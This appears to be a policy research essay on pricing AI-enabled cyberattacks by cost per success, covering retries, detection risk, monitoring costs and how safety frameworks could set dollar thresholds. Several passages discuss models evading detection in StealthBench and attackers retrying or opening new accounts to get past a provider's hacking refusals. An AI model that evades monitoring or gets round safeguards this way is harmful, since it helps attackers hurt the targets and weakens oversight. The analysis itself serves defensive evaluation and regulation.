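Erol and colleagues fitted a curve to their data with one part that shrinks exponentially and another that stays constant. Their halving times describe only the shrinking part. For simple arithmetic and for questions that test knowledge, the price dropped sharply after the first few models and then levelled off.

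*F* doesn't fall with the token price, but it can still fall as models improve. A model with a higher success rate needs fewer costly checks for each success, and a more capable model may take over the specialist's work altogether, as Claude Mythos Preview did for Anthropic's engineers.

### Cheaper models that fail more often

A cheaper, less capable model can bring the cost of a successful attack below the threshold before a more capable one does. In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and other agent work. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of AI SWE, a private set of software tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Ergo cost about a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

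Amazon puts Ergo's average cost at $1.41 per task, or $2.16 per success. If Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much per task, each of its successes costs $16.53, or 7.7 times as much as Ergo's. Ergo is then far ahead on cost per success, even though Opus 5.5 looks clearly more capable by success rate. At a tenth of the price per task, Ergo would stay ahead as long as it solved more than 8.5% of the tasks.

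The figures are averages for programming tasks, and they come from the company selling Ergo. If Ergo never solves some of the tasks that Opus 5.5 solves, its lower price doesn't help someone who needs one of those. The gap in success rates was wider on Amazon's longest tasks, where Ergo solved 20.5% and Opus 5.5 solved 60.1%. Amazon gives no costs for those, but at a tenth of Opus 5.5's price, Ergo would still be about 3.4 times cheaper per success. Beam, another open-weight model, solved 0.8% and would have to be more than 75 times cheaper than Opus 5.5 to match its cost per success. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved none, so its low price doesn't help.

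The cheapest model to use for an attack may be one that nobody thought dangerous enough to test carefully. Developers mostly test their most capable models, which shows them what attacks have become possible. Finding the lowest cost of those attacks also requires testing cheaper models on the same tasks, with enough runs to measure a low success rate.

### Open-weight models

What an attacker pays to use a closed model can go up again if the provider raises its prices, blocks accounts or withdraws the model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so the cost of using one can rise only if hardware gets more expensive, as it did for renters in 2026.

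Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October, using a different set of tests. So the same attack may be available from an open-weight model, with no provider to refuse it, roughly half a year after a closed model makes it affordable. But AISI cautions that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps some closed models made in April 2026.

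Some of these attacks already cost close to what Irregular considers affordable. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If that price falls fivefold in a year, a similar exploit will then cost about $200.

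An attacker's cost of running an open-weight model depends on the hardware. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). At one byte each, they need 1.1 terabytes of memory, which takes about fourteen processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most would rent it or pay a hosting company. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. But a hosting company can watch for misuse and close the account, as the provider of a closed model can.

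Smaller models run on a single graphics card. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models for a consumer card were a year or less behind the frontier. Someone who already owns such a card pays only for electricity, perhaps $2 for a full day of use. The main limit is then time, since an attempt that uses 50 million tokens takes almost six days at 100 tokens a second. A price in dollars is a poor measure of what limits this attacker, and an evaluator would do better to report how long a success takes on a given card.

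The cost of running an open-weight model should fall fairly slowly after its release. Its weights stay the same, so savings come from better software for running it and cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that computing gets 30% cheaper each year. At that rate alone, a $10,000 attack would take more than six years to reach $1,000. Users can shorten that time by training the model further on the task, as the Princeton researchers did with a hacking agent for less than $36.

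### Which unit ages best?

Irregular suggests that evaluators deal with falling prices by rerunning their benchmarks regularly or reporting token counts alongside dollars. If prices fall tenfold a year, an evaluator who tests every six months will find them at about a third of what they were at the previous test. Each rerun has to include the cheapest current models, because retesting last year's model mostly confirms last year's price. Regular testing can be expensive, since Gundlach and colleagues found that running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars.

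Reporting token counts is much cheaper, and it lets readers update an old result when prices change. The correction to GPT-5.2's published prices in the last section was possible only because all its token prices had risen by the same 40%. Usually, a reader would need a separate count for each kind of token, since GPT-5.2's output tokens cost 80 times as much as its cached input tokens. Token counts let readers update only the first of the three factors, though, because they can't be used to predict how many tokens next year's model will need or how often it will succeed. A threshold in tokens would also be the same for very different models, even though a million tokens cost 71 times as much with Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

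A threshold could instead be based on the amount of computation one success takes. Discounts, subscriptions and GPU shortages would then make no difference. But outsiders usually can't calculate this amount for closed models, because developers rarely publish the models' size. The computation needed for a given result is also falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce it about threefold a year, so a computation threshold would still go out of date, though more slowly than a dollar threshold. The same computing power can also run more AI agents than before. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

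Hours of human labour are a more intuitive unit for an attack's cost. At $100 an hour, Irregular's $965 attack costs as much as almost ten hours of a specialist's work, a useful comparison for an attacker deciding whether to hire one. But wages change by only a few percent a year, so the cost in hours falls almost exactly as fast as the cost in dollars.

Attacks are getting cheaper, and a different unit of measurement wouldn't alter that. Dollars are a useful unit because attackers' budgets are in dollars too. A criminal who can spend $1,000 this year can probably spend about $1,000 next year, so the threshold keeps its meaning. The test result does go out of date as prices fall, so a report should give the date of the test, the token counts and the prices used.

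### A margin for the years ahead

A regulator can also allow for the fall in advance. If it will take *h* years before anyone can test again and put new safeguards in place, the regulator should act now on any attack that costs less than

*T* × *g*^*h*

For a threshold of $1,000, the price at which to act is:

| Yearly fall in price | Six months ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
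| 3 times | $1,700 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 5 times | $2,200 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 times | $3,200 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The regulator should subtract from the threshold any costs that don't fall with the price of inference, then multiply what remains and compare the result with the inference cost alone. Irregular's buffer for attackers with better tools than the evaluator's raises the threshold further. If such tools could cut the cost to a third, the one-year figure for a tenfold fall in inference prices becomes $30,000.

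Margins soon become so large that they are hard to justify. If costs fall tenfold a year, a regulator looking two years ahead would have to act on attacks that cost $100,000 today, and impose safeguards on many models that few criminals could yet afford to use. Frequent testing allows a smaller margin, but it doesn't help with open-weight models because their release can't be undone after a later test. The developer has to look ahead for as long as the model will be useful to attackers, but can use the slower rate at which that one model gets cheaper. If its cost falls 1.4-fold a year for five years, the margin is about 5.4-fold, plus an allowance for further training and better tools.

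A margin can't be applied to an attack that no model has yet managed, because there is no price to multiply. For example, the price of breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network was unknown with GPT-5.6 Sol, but with GPT-6 Astra it was the cost of a single run.

### How cryptographers chose key lengths

Cryptographers have dealt with falling computing prices for decades, because a file someone encrypts today may have to stay secret for twenty years. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Lenstra and Verheul worked out how long a key must be to remain safe until a given year. They started from DES, an American standard cipher with a 56-bit key, and assumed it was strong enough for commercial use in 1982. They then estimated how much more work it would have to take to break a cipher in later years for it to offer the same protection.

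They assumed that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Together, these raise the amount of work an attacker can afford by about 1.7 times a year. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so the length needed in year *y* is

56 + (*y* − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

This gives 71.3 bits for 2002, or 72 after rounding up, and 86 bits for 2020. For ciphers such as RSA, where mathematicians keep finding better attacks, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that the work needed to break them halves every 18 months, which raises the yearly factor to about 2.7.

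This is the same calculation as *T* × *g*^*h*, with *g* split into cheaper computing, better methods and richer attackers. Separating them lets readers who disagree with one assumption change it and recalculate. An AI evaluator could likewise estimate changes in hardware prices, model efficiency and attackers' budgets separately, instead of choosing a single figure for *g*. Growing budgets would raise the threshold, which a regulator might otherwise leave at $1,000 for years.

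Cryptographers, however, can build in much longer margins. Even if attacks on a cipher got ten times cheaper every year, 67 extra bits would cover twenty years, and encrypting a file with a longer key takes little extra computation. An AI developer has no comparable way to double the cost of an attack. It can restrict who uses the model and give defenders time to repair their software, but both become harder as more models can carry out the same attack.

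## When does the chance of success matter more than its cost?

The cost per success is a good guide to risk if the attacker can retry freely, attempts are independent, money limits their number, and a success is worth the same whenever it comes. When one of these conditions fails, the chance that a single attempt succeeds can matter more. For example, someone who has copied an encrypted file can guess at the key in private until their money runs out, but attacks on a running system mostly take place on somebody else's machines, where a failed attempt may be noticed.

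Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. If money is the limit, an attacker with budget *B* can make *B*/*c* attempts at a cost of *c* each. The expected number of successes is then *Bp*/*c*, which is the budget divided by the cost per success. If something else stops the attacker after *M* attempts, the expected number is *Mp*, and the cost of an attempt drops out.

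For example, runs of Irregular's cryptographic challenge cost $3.81 each and succeeded 1.7% of the time. At those rates, $1,000 pays for 262 runs, which would produce four or five successes on average. An attacker who can make only 20 attempts should expect 0.34 successes, and cheaper tokens would not change that.

### When a failure can end the attack

Often there is no fixed limit on attempts, but each failure may lead a defender to repair the flaw or block the attacker. Suppose each failure closes the attack path with probability *d*, and let *S* be the chance of eventual success with an unlimited budget. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it fails but leaves the path open, and the attacker is back at the start. So *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives

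*S* = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

| Chance that a failure closes the path | 1.7% success per attempt | 10% success per attempt | 50% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 26% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 8% | 36% | 83% |
| 100% | 1.7% | 10% | 50% |

More money hardly helps an attacker in this position. With *d* at 5% and a 1.7% success rate, a budget for 50 attempts (about $190) gives a 25% chance of success, and an unlimited budget adds less than one percentage point. When the attacker could always retry after a failure, $514 was enough for a 90% chance. With *d* at 5%, no budget is enough at this success rate, and a 90% chance requires a model that succeeds on about 31% of attempts.

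### More targets bring the price back

An attacker who loses access to one target can often move to another. With a 1.7% success rate per attempt and *d* = 5%, the attacker makes about 15 attempts at each target before getting in or losing access. Those attempts cost about $58 in total and succeed 26% of the time. Dividing the cost by the chance of success gives $224 per success, the same as when the attacker can retry without risking access. An attacker who tries ten such targets has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

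The price stays at $224 only if new targets cost nothing to find. If preparing each target costs $100, the price rises to about $613, because the attacker needs almost four targets per success. At a 50% success rate, preparation would add only $105 per success. The price also depends on the targets being independent. If companies share what they learn about attacks, a failed attack on one may lead all the others to block the same method.

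Irregular intends its measure for attackers who go after many targets, and treats a skilled group pursuing one live system separately. A failed attack by such a group can alert the defenders and have legal or political consequences. To assess that threat, Irregular would consider how sensitive the target is, how much exposure the attacker can tolerate, what part humans play, and how many attempts the attacker can make before being detected.

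Irregular also points out that some actors care little about public accusations. A state like that can spread its attempts over many targets, while a criminal gang set on robbing one particular bank has to worry about each failure. So whether the chance of success matters more than its cost doesn't depend entirely on whether the attacker is a criminal or a state.

### Why OpenAI counts first attempts

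For CVE-Bench, a set of known vulnerabilities in web applications, OpenAI reports pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. It wants to measure consistency, which affects both the cost of finding vulnerabilities and whether the model could evade systems that look for large numbers of attempts. In the formulas, a higher *p* lowers *c*/*p* and raises *S*. Pass@1 suits this test because the agent had no source code and had to probe each application remotely, and in a real attack the owner's logs could record every failure.

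OpenAI also studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, and found that each had required advanced exploits, the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish, and consistency. But its other hacking tests require less consistency. It reports pass@12 for competition challenges, and it counts a simulated network as passed if at least one of 16 runs succeeds. A model that succeeds in 4.2% of runs has an even chance of passing such a network. If a fifth of failures ended the attack, the same model would eventually get in only 18% of the time.

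Pass@1 also has weaknesses. Because it is an average, it can hide a mix of tasks that the model always solves and tasks that it never solves. An attacker who knew which tasks the model always solves could attempt only those and never risk a failure. Pass@1 also leaves out the cost of each attempt, so a model could score higher just because ten times as much was spent on each one.

### Can detection be part of the price?

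The best reply to the problem of detection is to count it as an expense. Suppose detection costs the attacker *L* in lost servers, accounts and exploits, after which they move to a similar target. Then

cost per success = [*c* + (1 − *p*)*dL*] / *p*

With *L* at $1,000 and *d* at 5%, the $224 attack costs about $3,100. If it succeeded 50% of the time and each run cost the same, it would cost only $58. So the cost per success can reflect the advantage of a higher success rate, if someone has measured *d* and *L*.

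Evaluators rarely account for detection. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it included no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Calculating a price from such a test means assuming that *d* is zero. Irregular lists the absence of live defences among the limits of its own measure, since they affect both whether a model succeeds and what a success costs.

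In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) tried to measure discretion by giving eight models 14 hacking tasks that an agent could complete discreetly or carelessly. Three language models judged the record of each run. The agents completed the task in 68% of 771 runs, but completed it discreetly in only 44%. If all runs cost the same, a discreet success would cost about 56% more than a success of any kind.

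That average hides large differences between tasks. On one task, the agents reached the goal in 38 of 54 runs, but the judges found all 38 careless. On four of the tasks, no model succeeded discreetly, so there is no cost per discreet success to report. The results may understate what a careful criminal could do, because the instructions did not ask the agents to be discreet. The judges also assessed the agents' conduct, which only roughly indicates whether a real monitoring system would have raised the alarm.

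Newer models may make attacks cheaper before they make them harder to detect. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its runs on short network challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra succeeded in 100% of runs and Sol in 85%. Their success rates at evading detection were nearly the same, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol.

Putting a price on detection doesn't work when an attacker has only one target. The formula averages over many attacks, but this attacker can't make up for a failure by trying elsewhere. An evaluator also can't reliably estimate the dollar cost of a diplomatic crisis or a prison sentence.

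### Attackers with money to spare

An intelligence service can probably spend $100,000 on tokens as easily as $1,000, so a hundredfold fall in price may change little about what it does. But a rise in the success rate from 1.7% to 50% would matter a great deal, because it would raise the chance of getting into a watched target from 26% to 95% when *d* is 5%.

Irregular answers that well-funded experts already attack carefully chosen targets without AI. It says the biggest change could be in the number of complex attacks by groups that have lacked the skill, and those groups have to watch their spending. Anterola and colleagues make a similar assumption in their central calculation. They model five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals who attack in volume up to states, and assume that AI raises the chance of success only for the lower three. These figures are their own estimates,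 chosen for illustration.

The argument for measuring the cost of a success is weaker if a model can do something that a state's own experts can't. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. If a later model succeeded in half of its attacks on such targets, states would gain a new ability, and it would hardly matter to them whether each success cost $500 or $50,000.

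Even rich attackers have limits. An agency that wants to break into 100,000 systems has to consider the cost of each break-in. So does an agency whose experts must supervise the runs, because their time may be the scarce resource.

### When something other than money runs out

In biology, an attacker can run out of time, materials or skilled people well before running out of money for tokens. Suppose one laboratory attempt takes eight weeks, so that a small group can make six in a year. Even if tokens were free, the group's chance of succeeding within the year would be about 10% if each attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, and about 98% if each had a 50% chance.

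An evaluator can add labour and equipment to the price, as with the costly checks discussed earlier. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI needed about 3,000 hours of work per success, or $60,000 at $20 an hour. A richer group could hire more people and run several attempts at once. But it can't simply buy a controlled material, and each new recruit is another person who might go to the police.

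Some of the necessary skill is also hard to buy or write down. OpenAI tests models on troubleshooting questions whose answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure. All the models it compared scored above a strong PhD-level expert (63%), but none scored above the experts' consensus (80%). Good written answers don't show how often a novice would succeed in the lab, however. Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence on biology to support a numerical limit.

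Deadlines also limit the number of attempts. A stolen password is worthless once its owner changes it, and an exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch. If *d* is the chance, after each failed attempt, that a later success would be worthless, the retry formula gives the chance of succeeding in time.

A hacker can often get round a deadline by paying for many runs at once. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest break-in to AISI's hardest simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. At that speed, one agent could make four attempts a day, and a hundred agents could make more than 400. But a security team would easily notice a hundred agents on one company's network, and the simulation had no such team. A setup error also gave the model a head start.

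### Operations in which every step must work

Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that a multi-stage attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its stages, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones worked. Small differences in reliability then become large ones. The table applies this to an attack with 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulation The Last Ones, and assumes that each try at a step costs $1:

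| Success rate per step | Whole attack, with no retries | Average cost if the attacker can retry each step freely | Whole attack, if 5% of failed tries end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 billion | $64 | 21% |
| 90% | 3.4% | $36 | 84% |
| 98% | 52% | $33 | 97% |

If retries carry no penalty, even an agent that fails half its steps completes the attack for $64, less than twice the cost with the 90% agent. This holds only if the agent can resume from the failed step. If every failure sent the 90% agent back to the beginning, it would need about 281 step attempts instead of 36.

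When a failure can end the attack, the 90% agent is four times as likely as the other to finish, even though its price advantage is modest when retries are free. A price from a test without defenders is therefore least informative for long operations.

When an attacker has alternative routes, the chance of success is higher than multiplying the probabilities for each stage along a single route suggests. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can enter a network through a phishing email or a software vulnerability. If each works 30% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 51%. An agent that notices a dead end and takes another route effectively gets another attempt at that stage.

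### Tasks that no number of attempts solves

Calculating the price this way also assumes that the next attempt has the same chance of success as the last. If a model lacks some necessary skill, all its attempts fail for the same reason. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% and solved nine of the ten at least once. If it can never solve the tenth, its average on the other nine is about 66%, and an attacker would need one or two attempts at a typical one of those but would fail at the tenth however much they spent.

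On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 63% of the easy group, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the top group, Elite. Those failures still put a lower limit on the price of a success, but only for the model tested. Nobody could have predicted Astra's $50 break-in from the limit set by Sol's failed attempts at AISI's hardest network, however much AISI had spent on them.

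For such tasks, the first success is the important change. A rise from 0% to 1% barely changes an average success rate, but it shows that the model can do the task at all. Once it can, retries and cheaper inference start to matter.

### What monitoring can do, and what it costs

Defenders can try to raise *d*. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $100,000. If an attacker succeeds on 1.7% of attempts, raising *d* from 5% to 20% cuts the chance that they eventually break in from 26% to 8%, which saves the company about $17,700 per attacker on average. Against an attacker who succeeds on half of attempts, the same increase saves about $11,900.

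Monitoring that responds only to failed attempts cannot reduce the attacker's chance of success below *p*. Against a consistent model, defenders have to interrupt the run that would have succeeded. In one simulation in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a defending AI agent detected the attacker after 32 minutes and fully contained the attack at 48 minutes. That is far quicker than the fastest break-in to AISI's network, though the networks and attackers were different. Another defending agent changed the passwords but left the monitoring records exposed, and the attacker read the new passwords in them.

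Investigating attempts also costs the defender money. In the defensive test by Kassianik and colleagues, running Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $9.60 for each full set of questions about two attacks, or $4.80 per attack. At that rate, investigating the average of 59 attempts needed for one success on the cryptographic challenge would cost $283, more than the $224 the attacker spends. If nine in ten alerts were harmless, the cost would be ten times as high. These figures exclude log storage, infrastructure and human analysts' time.

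Irregular expects cheap attacks to overload the people who sort through alerts. If so, *d* may fall as attempts multiply, because analysts overlook more of them. Retries would then become safer for attackers as well as cheaper. Automatic blocks avoid this problem because they cost almost nothing per attempt, but strict ones also block legitimate users.

The company that provides the model can watch for repeated attempts too. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If repeated requests were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average instead of two or three. The extra tries would add very little to the price, because a refusal costs about a cent. Refusals become a stronger barrier if they put the account at risk. If each refusal had a one-in-five chance of getting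 the account closed, the attacker's chance of getting through before that happened would be 32% with Astra and 78% with Sol.

OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, and has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Cost per success then becomes the relevant measure again, with the price of an account added to each new start. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no account to lose, so only the target's defences can limit the number of attempts.

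## How could a safety framework state a threshold as a cost?

To act on the price of an attack, a developer would have to write that price into its safety framework, the policy that sets out how dangerous a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. These policies increasingly have legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a framework that meets certain criteria for managing risk. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law is still unclear about what counts as a violation, and the vague wording of most thresholds makes violations harder to identify.

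### Thresholds in words

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, and Anterola and colleagues collected the thresholds that developers have published for hacking. In shortened form:

| Developer | What the model must be able to do | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
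| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | None |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Anthropic | No threshold for hacking since February 2026 | None |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws | None |
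| Meta | Take over a fully patched company network from start to finish, among other outcomes | Much less than the black-market price, or a short time |
| Magic | Make attacks much cheaper for experts, or put critical infrastructure within a student's reach | Tenfold cut in cost; $1 million and three months |

OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic used to list hacking as a possible threshold but had not settled the details. It still tests for hacking ability, but it has not committed to act on any result.

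Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant" because a developer can decide what they mean after seeing the results. Few thresholds specify whether the comparison is with people working without AI or with last year's models, or whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness when they scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Every framework scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm the company will accept.

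### How OpenAI tests the words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's thresholds, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on it, notes that it gives no details of the tests. Those appear in the report on each model. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used three hacking tests and scored each by a different rule. The table applies the rules to an imaginary model that succeeds in 5% of its runs at every task:

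| Test | Rule | The model's score | Success rate needed for an even chance of passing a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional competition challenges | Pass@12, estimated from 16 runs | 46% | 5.6% |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | Pass@1 | 5% | 50% |
| Cyber Range (simulated networks) | At least one success in 16 runs | 56% | 4.2% |

OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The imaginary model scores 5% on CVE-Bench, so it would stay below High even if an attacker could easily afford the 20 runs that a success takes on average.

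These rules limit the number of runs, so each implies a cost threshold. A model has a better than even chance of passing a simulated network if a success takes fewer than about 24 runs on average. At that limit, the average cost of a success is about $240 if a run costs $10 and $940 if it costs $40. Nobody has chosen this threshold, which changes with the cost of a run.

GPT-5.2 passed six of the nine networks, and the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed seven. But a model that fails 16 runs in a row could still have a success rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence, or about one success every six runs. OpenAI also warns that its error bars for pass@1 can be too narrow when a pass rate is close to zero. It concluded that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High in hacking. OpenAI included Irregular's costs per success in the same report but did not connect them to a threshold.

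By September 2026 the competition challenges and CVE-Bench had become too easy, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Their replacements are again scored by a mixture of rules. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, combines progress across five attempts. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can take programs apart without their source code, has results for both one attempt and four. For ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, OpenAI plots the success rate against tokens used, which is closer to a measure of cost.

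Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, though it may have seen some of the flaws in training. The cost of a success can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. It therefore used about a sixth as many tokens per solved challenge. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much, so each solved challenge cost a little less than half as much.

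OpenAI reports a similar comparison from Irregular, which put Astra's cost per success at about a third of Sol's, assuming their tokens cost the same. At list prices, it would be about five-sixths of Sol's. A threshold that required action when the cost of an attack fell to about a third would be met if token prices were equal, but not at list prices.

Astra was the first model to be rated Critical. OpenAI made that judgement without a set score, using its benchmarks and tests in which experts watched the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, and an outsider can't tell how many that means.

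### Frameworks that mention money

The AI developer Magic came closest to stating a threshold in dollars. Jackson and colleagues quote its policy, under which a model is critical if it makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to break critical infrastructure or find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model is also critical if it would give a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

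A threshold set at a tenfold cut in cost needs a starting point. If the starting point is an expert without AI who spends $200,000 to find a flaw, the threshold is $20,000. But if a developer compares each model only with the one before, three models in a row could each cut the cost threefold, 27-fold in total, and none would cross the threshold. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI in general can make rising risk look like normal progress.

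The $1 million condition specifies the attacker, the budget and the deadline, but describes the probability of success only as "substantial". If that means 50%, a model crosses the threshold once a success costs less than about $1.4 million on average. If it means 10%, the threshold is $9.5 million, more than six times as high.

Meta's framework compares the model with the black market, which is a sensible baseline because an attacker could hire a criminal instead. But black-market sellers can use AI too. If models push the going rate from $5,000 down to $500, an attack using a new model would have to cost much less than $500 to meet the threshold. Using black-market prices from a fixed date would keep the threshold from falling this way. Meta also accepts a short time in place of a low price, so a model could meet the threshold without making the attack cheaper.

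OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on important hacking tasks. The company later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. When planning Astra's safeguards, however, OpenAI still asked whether the model reduced the expertise, time, money or effort needed for each of several scenarios, such as an attack on the international financial system.

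Researchers at Google DeepMind have evaluated hacking ability by how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. A proposed laboratory trial in biology would have a budget of $50,000. Fixing the budget would make the result easy to interpret, since it would show whether that sum was enough. The research organisation FAR.AI grades the safeguards on AI models in dollar bands.

### From a price to a risk

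A price shows who can afford an attack. To get from there to a risk, one also has to know how many of those people would try, how much harm each success would do, and how much of that harm would have happened anyway. Anterola and colleagues include the last of these by subtracting the harm expected without AI:

extra harm = (*N* × *p* × *h* with AI) − (*N* × *p* × *h* without AI)

As before, *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* is the chance that each succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. They multiply the three for each type of attack and add up the products, then multiply the total harm with AI by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer, less than 1 for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly more than 1 for one that anyone can download.

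Their baseline is a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that keeping the extra harm below $1 billion a year would require limiting access to about 1.5% of the public level, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. They chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

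The same method can produce a cost threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack costs $100,000 without AI and does $500,000 of harm. Two hundred criminal groups can afford it, and each tenfold fall in price brings it within reach of ten times as many. One group in twenty that can afford the attack carries it out once a year:

| Cost per success | Groups that can afford it | Attacks a year | Total harm | Extra harm from AI |
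|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 200 | 10 | $5 million | None |
| $10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | $50 million | $45 million |
| $1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $500 million | $495 million |

If society will accept at most $50 million of extra harm a year, a regulator should require safeguards once the cost of one successful attack falls to about $9,100. But if half of the groups would attack, the threshold rises to $50,000, and if only one in 200 would, it falls to about $1,000. The share of groups that would attack is very hard to measure, so any cost threshold will depend heavily on a guess about how criminals behave.

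The assumption of one attack per group is probably also too low. The ten groups that were already paying $100,000 could each buy ten successes at $10,000, which would nearly double the total. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. But attackers presumably start with the most valuable targets, so later successes may do less harm.

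These uncertainties are a reason to state the acceptable risk separately from the cost line. If a framework gives only the $10,000 line, nobody can check whether it is too high or tell when new evidence should change it. Stating the $50 million of acceptable risk as well would let a regulator recalculate the line after learning that more groups attack than expected. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance lets people see when a company weakens its standards. As Koessler and colleagues advise for capability thresholds, the risk limit should help to set the line, and the developer should then test against it.

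### A draft

A complete cost threshold needs an outcome, an attacker, the attacker's resources, a level of confidence and a period. For example:

> The developer must apply stronger safeguards unless it shows, with 95% confidence, that taking over a fully patched and monitored company network would cost an attacker more than $10,000 in inference per success. The attacker has an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, three months, the model without its safeguards, and any publicly available tools. The cost must stay above $10,000 for two years after release.

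The outcome resembles Meta's but adds monitoring. Without monitoring, the strongest models would already exceed the threshold, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, one of which cost about $50. The developer would therefore need a test network with working defences, which few existing tests have.

Amazon's framework uses an attacker with undergraduate-level knowledge. An expert might spend much less by steering the model away from dead ends, so a developer worried about experts would need a second threshold. The three-month limit rules out plans that are cheap but take years. Counting only inference costs makes the test easier to repeat, but the regulator then has to consider wages and servers when setting the $10,000 threshold.

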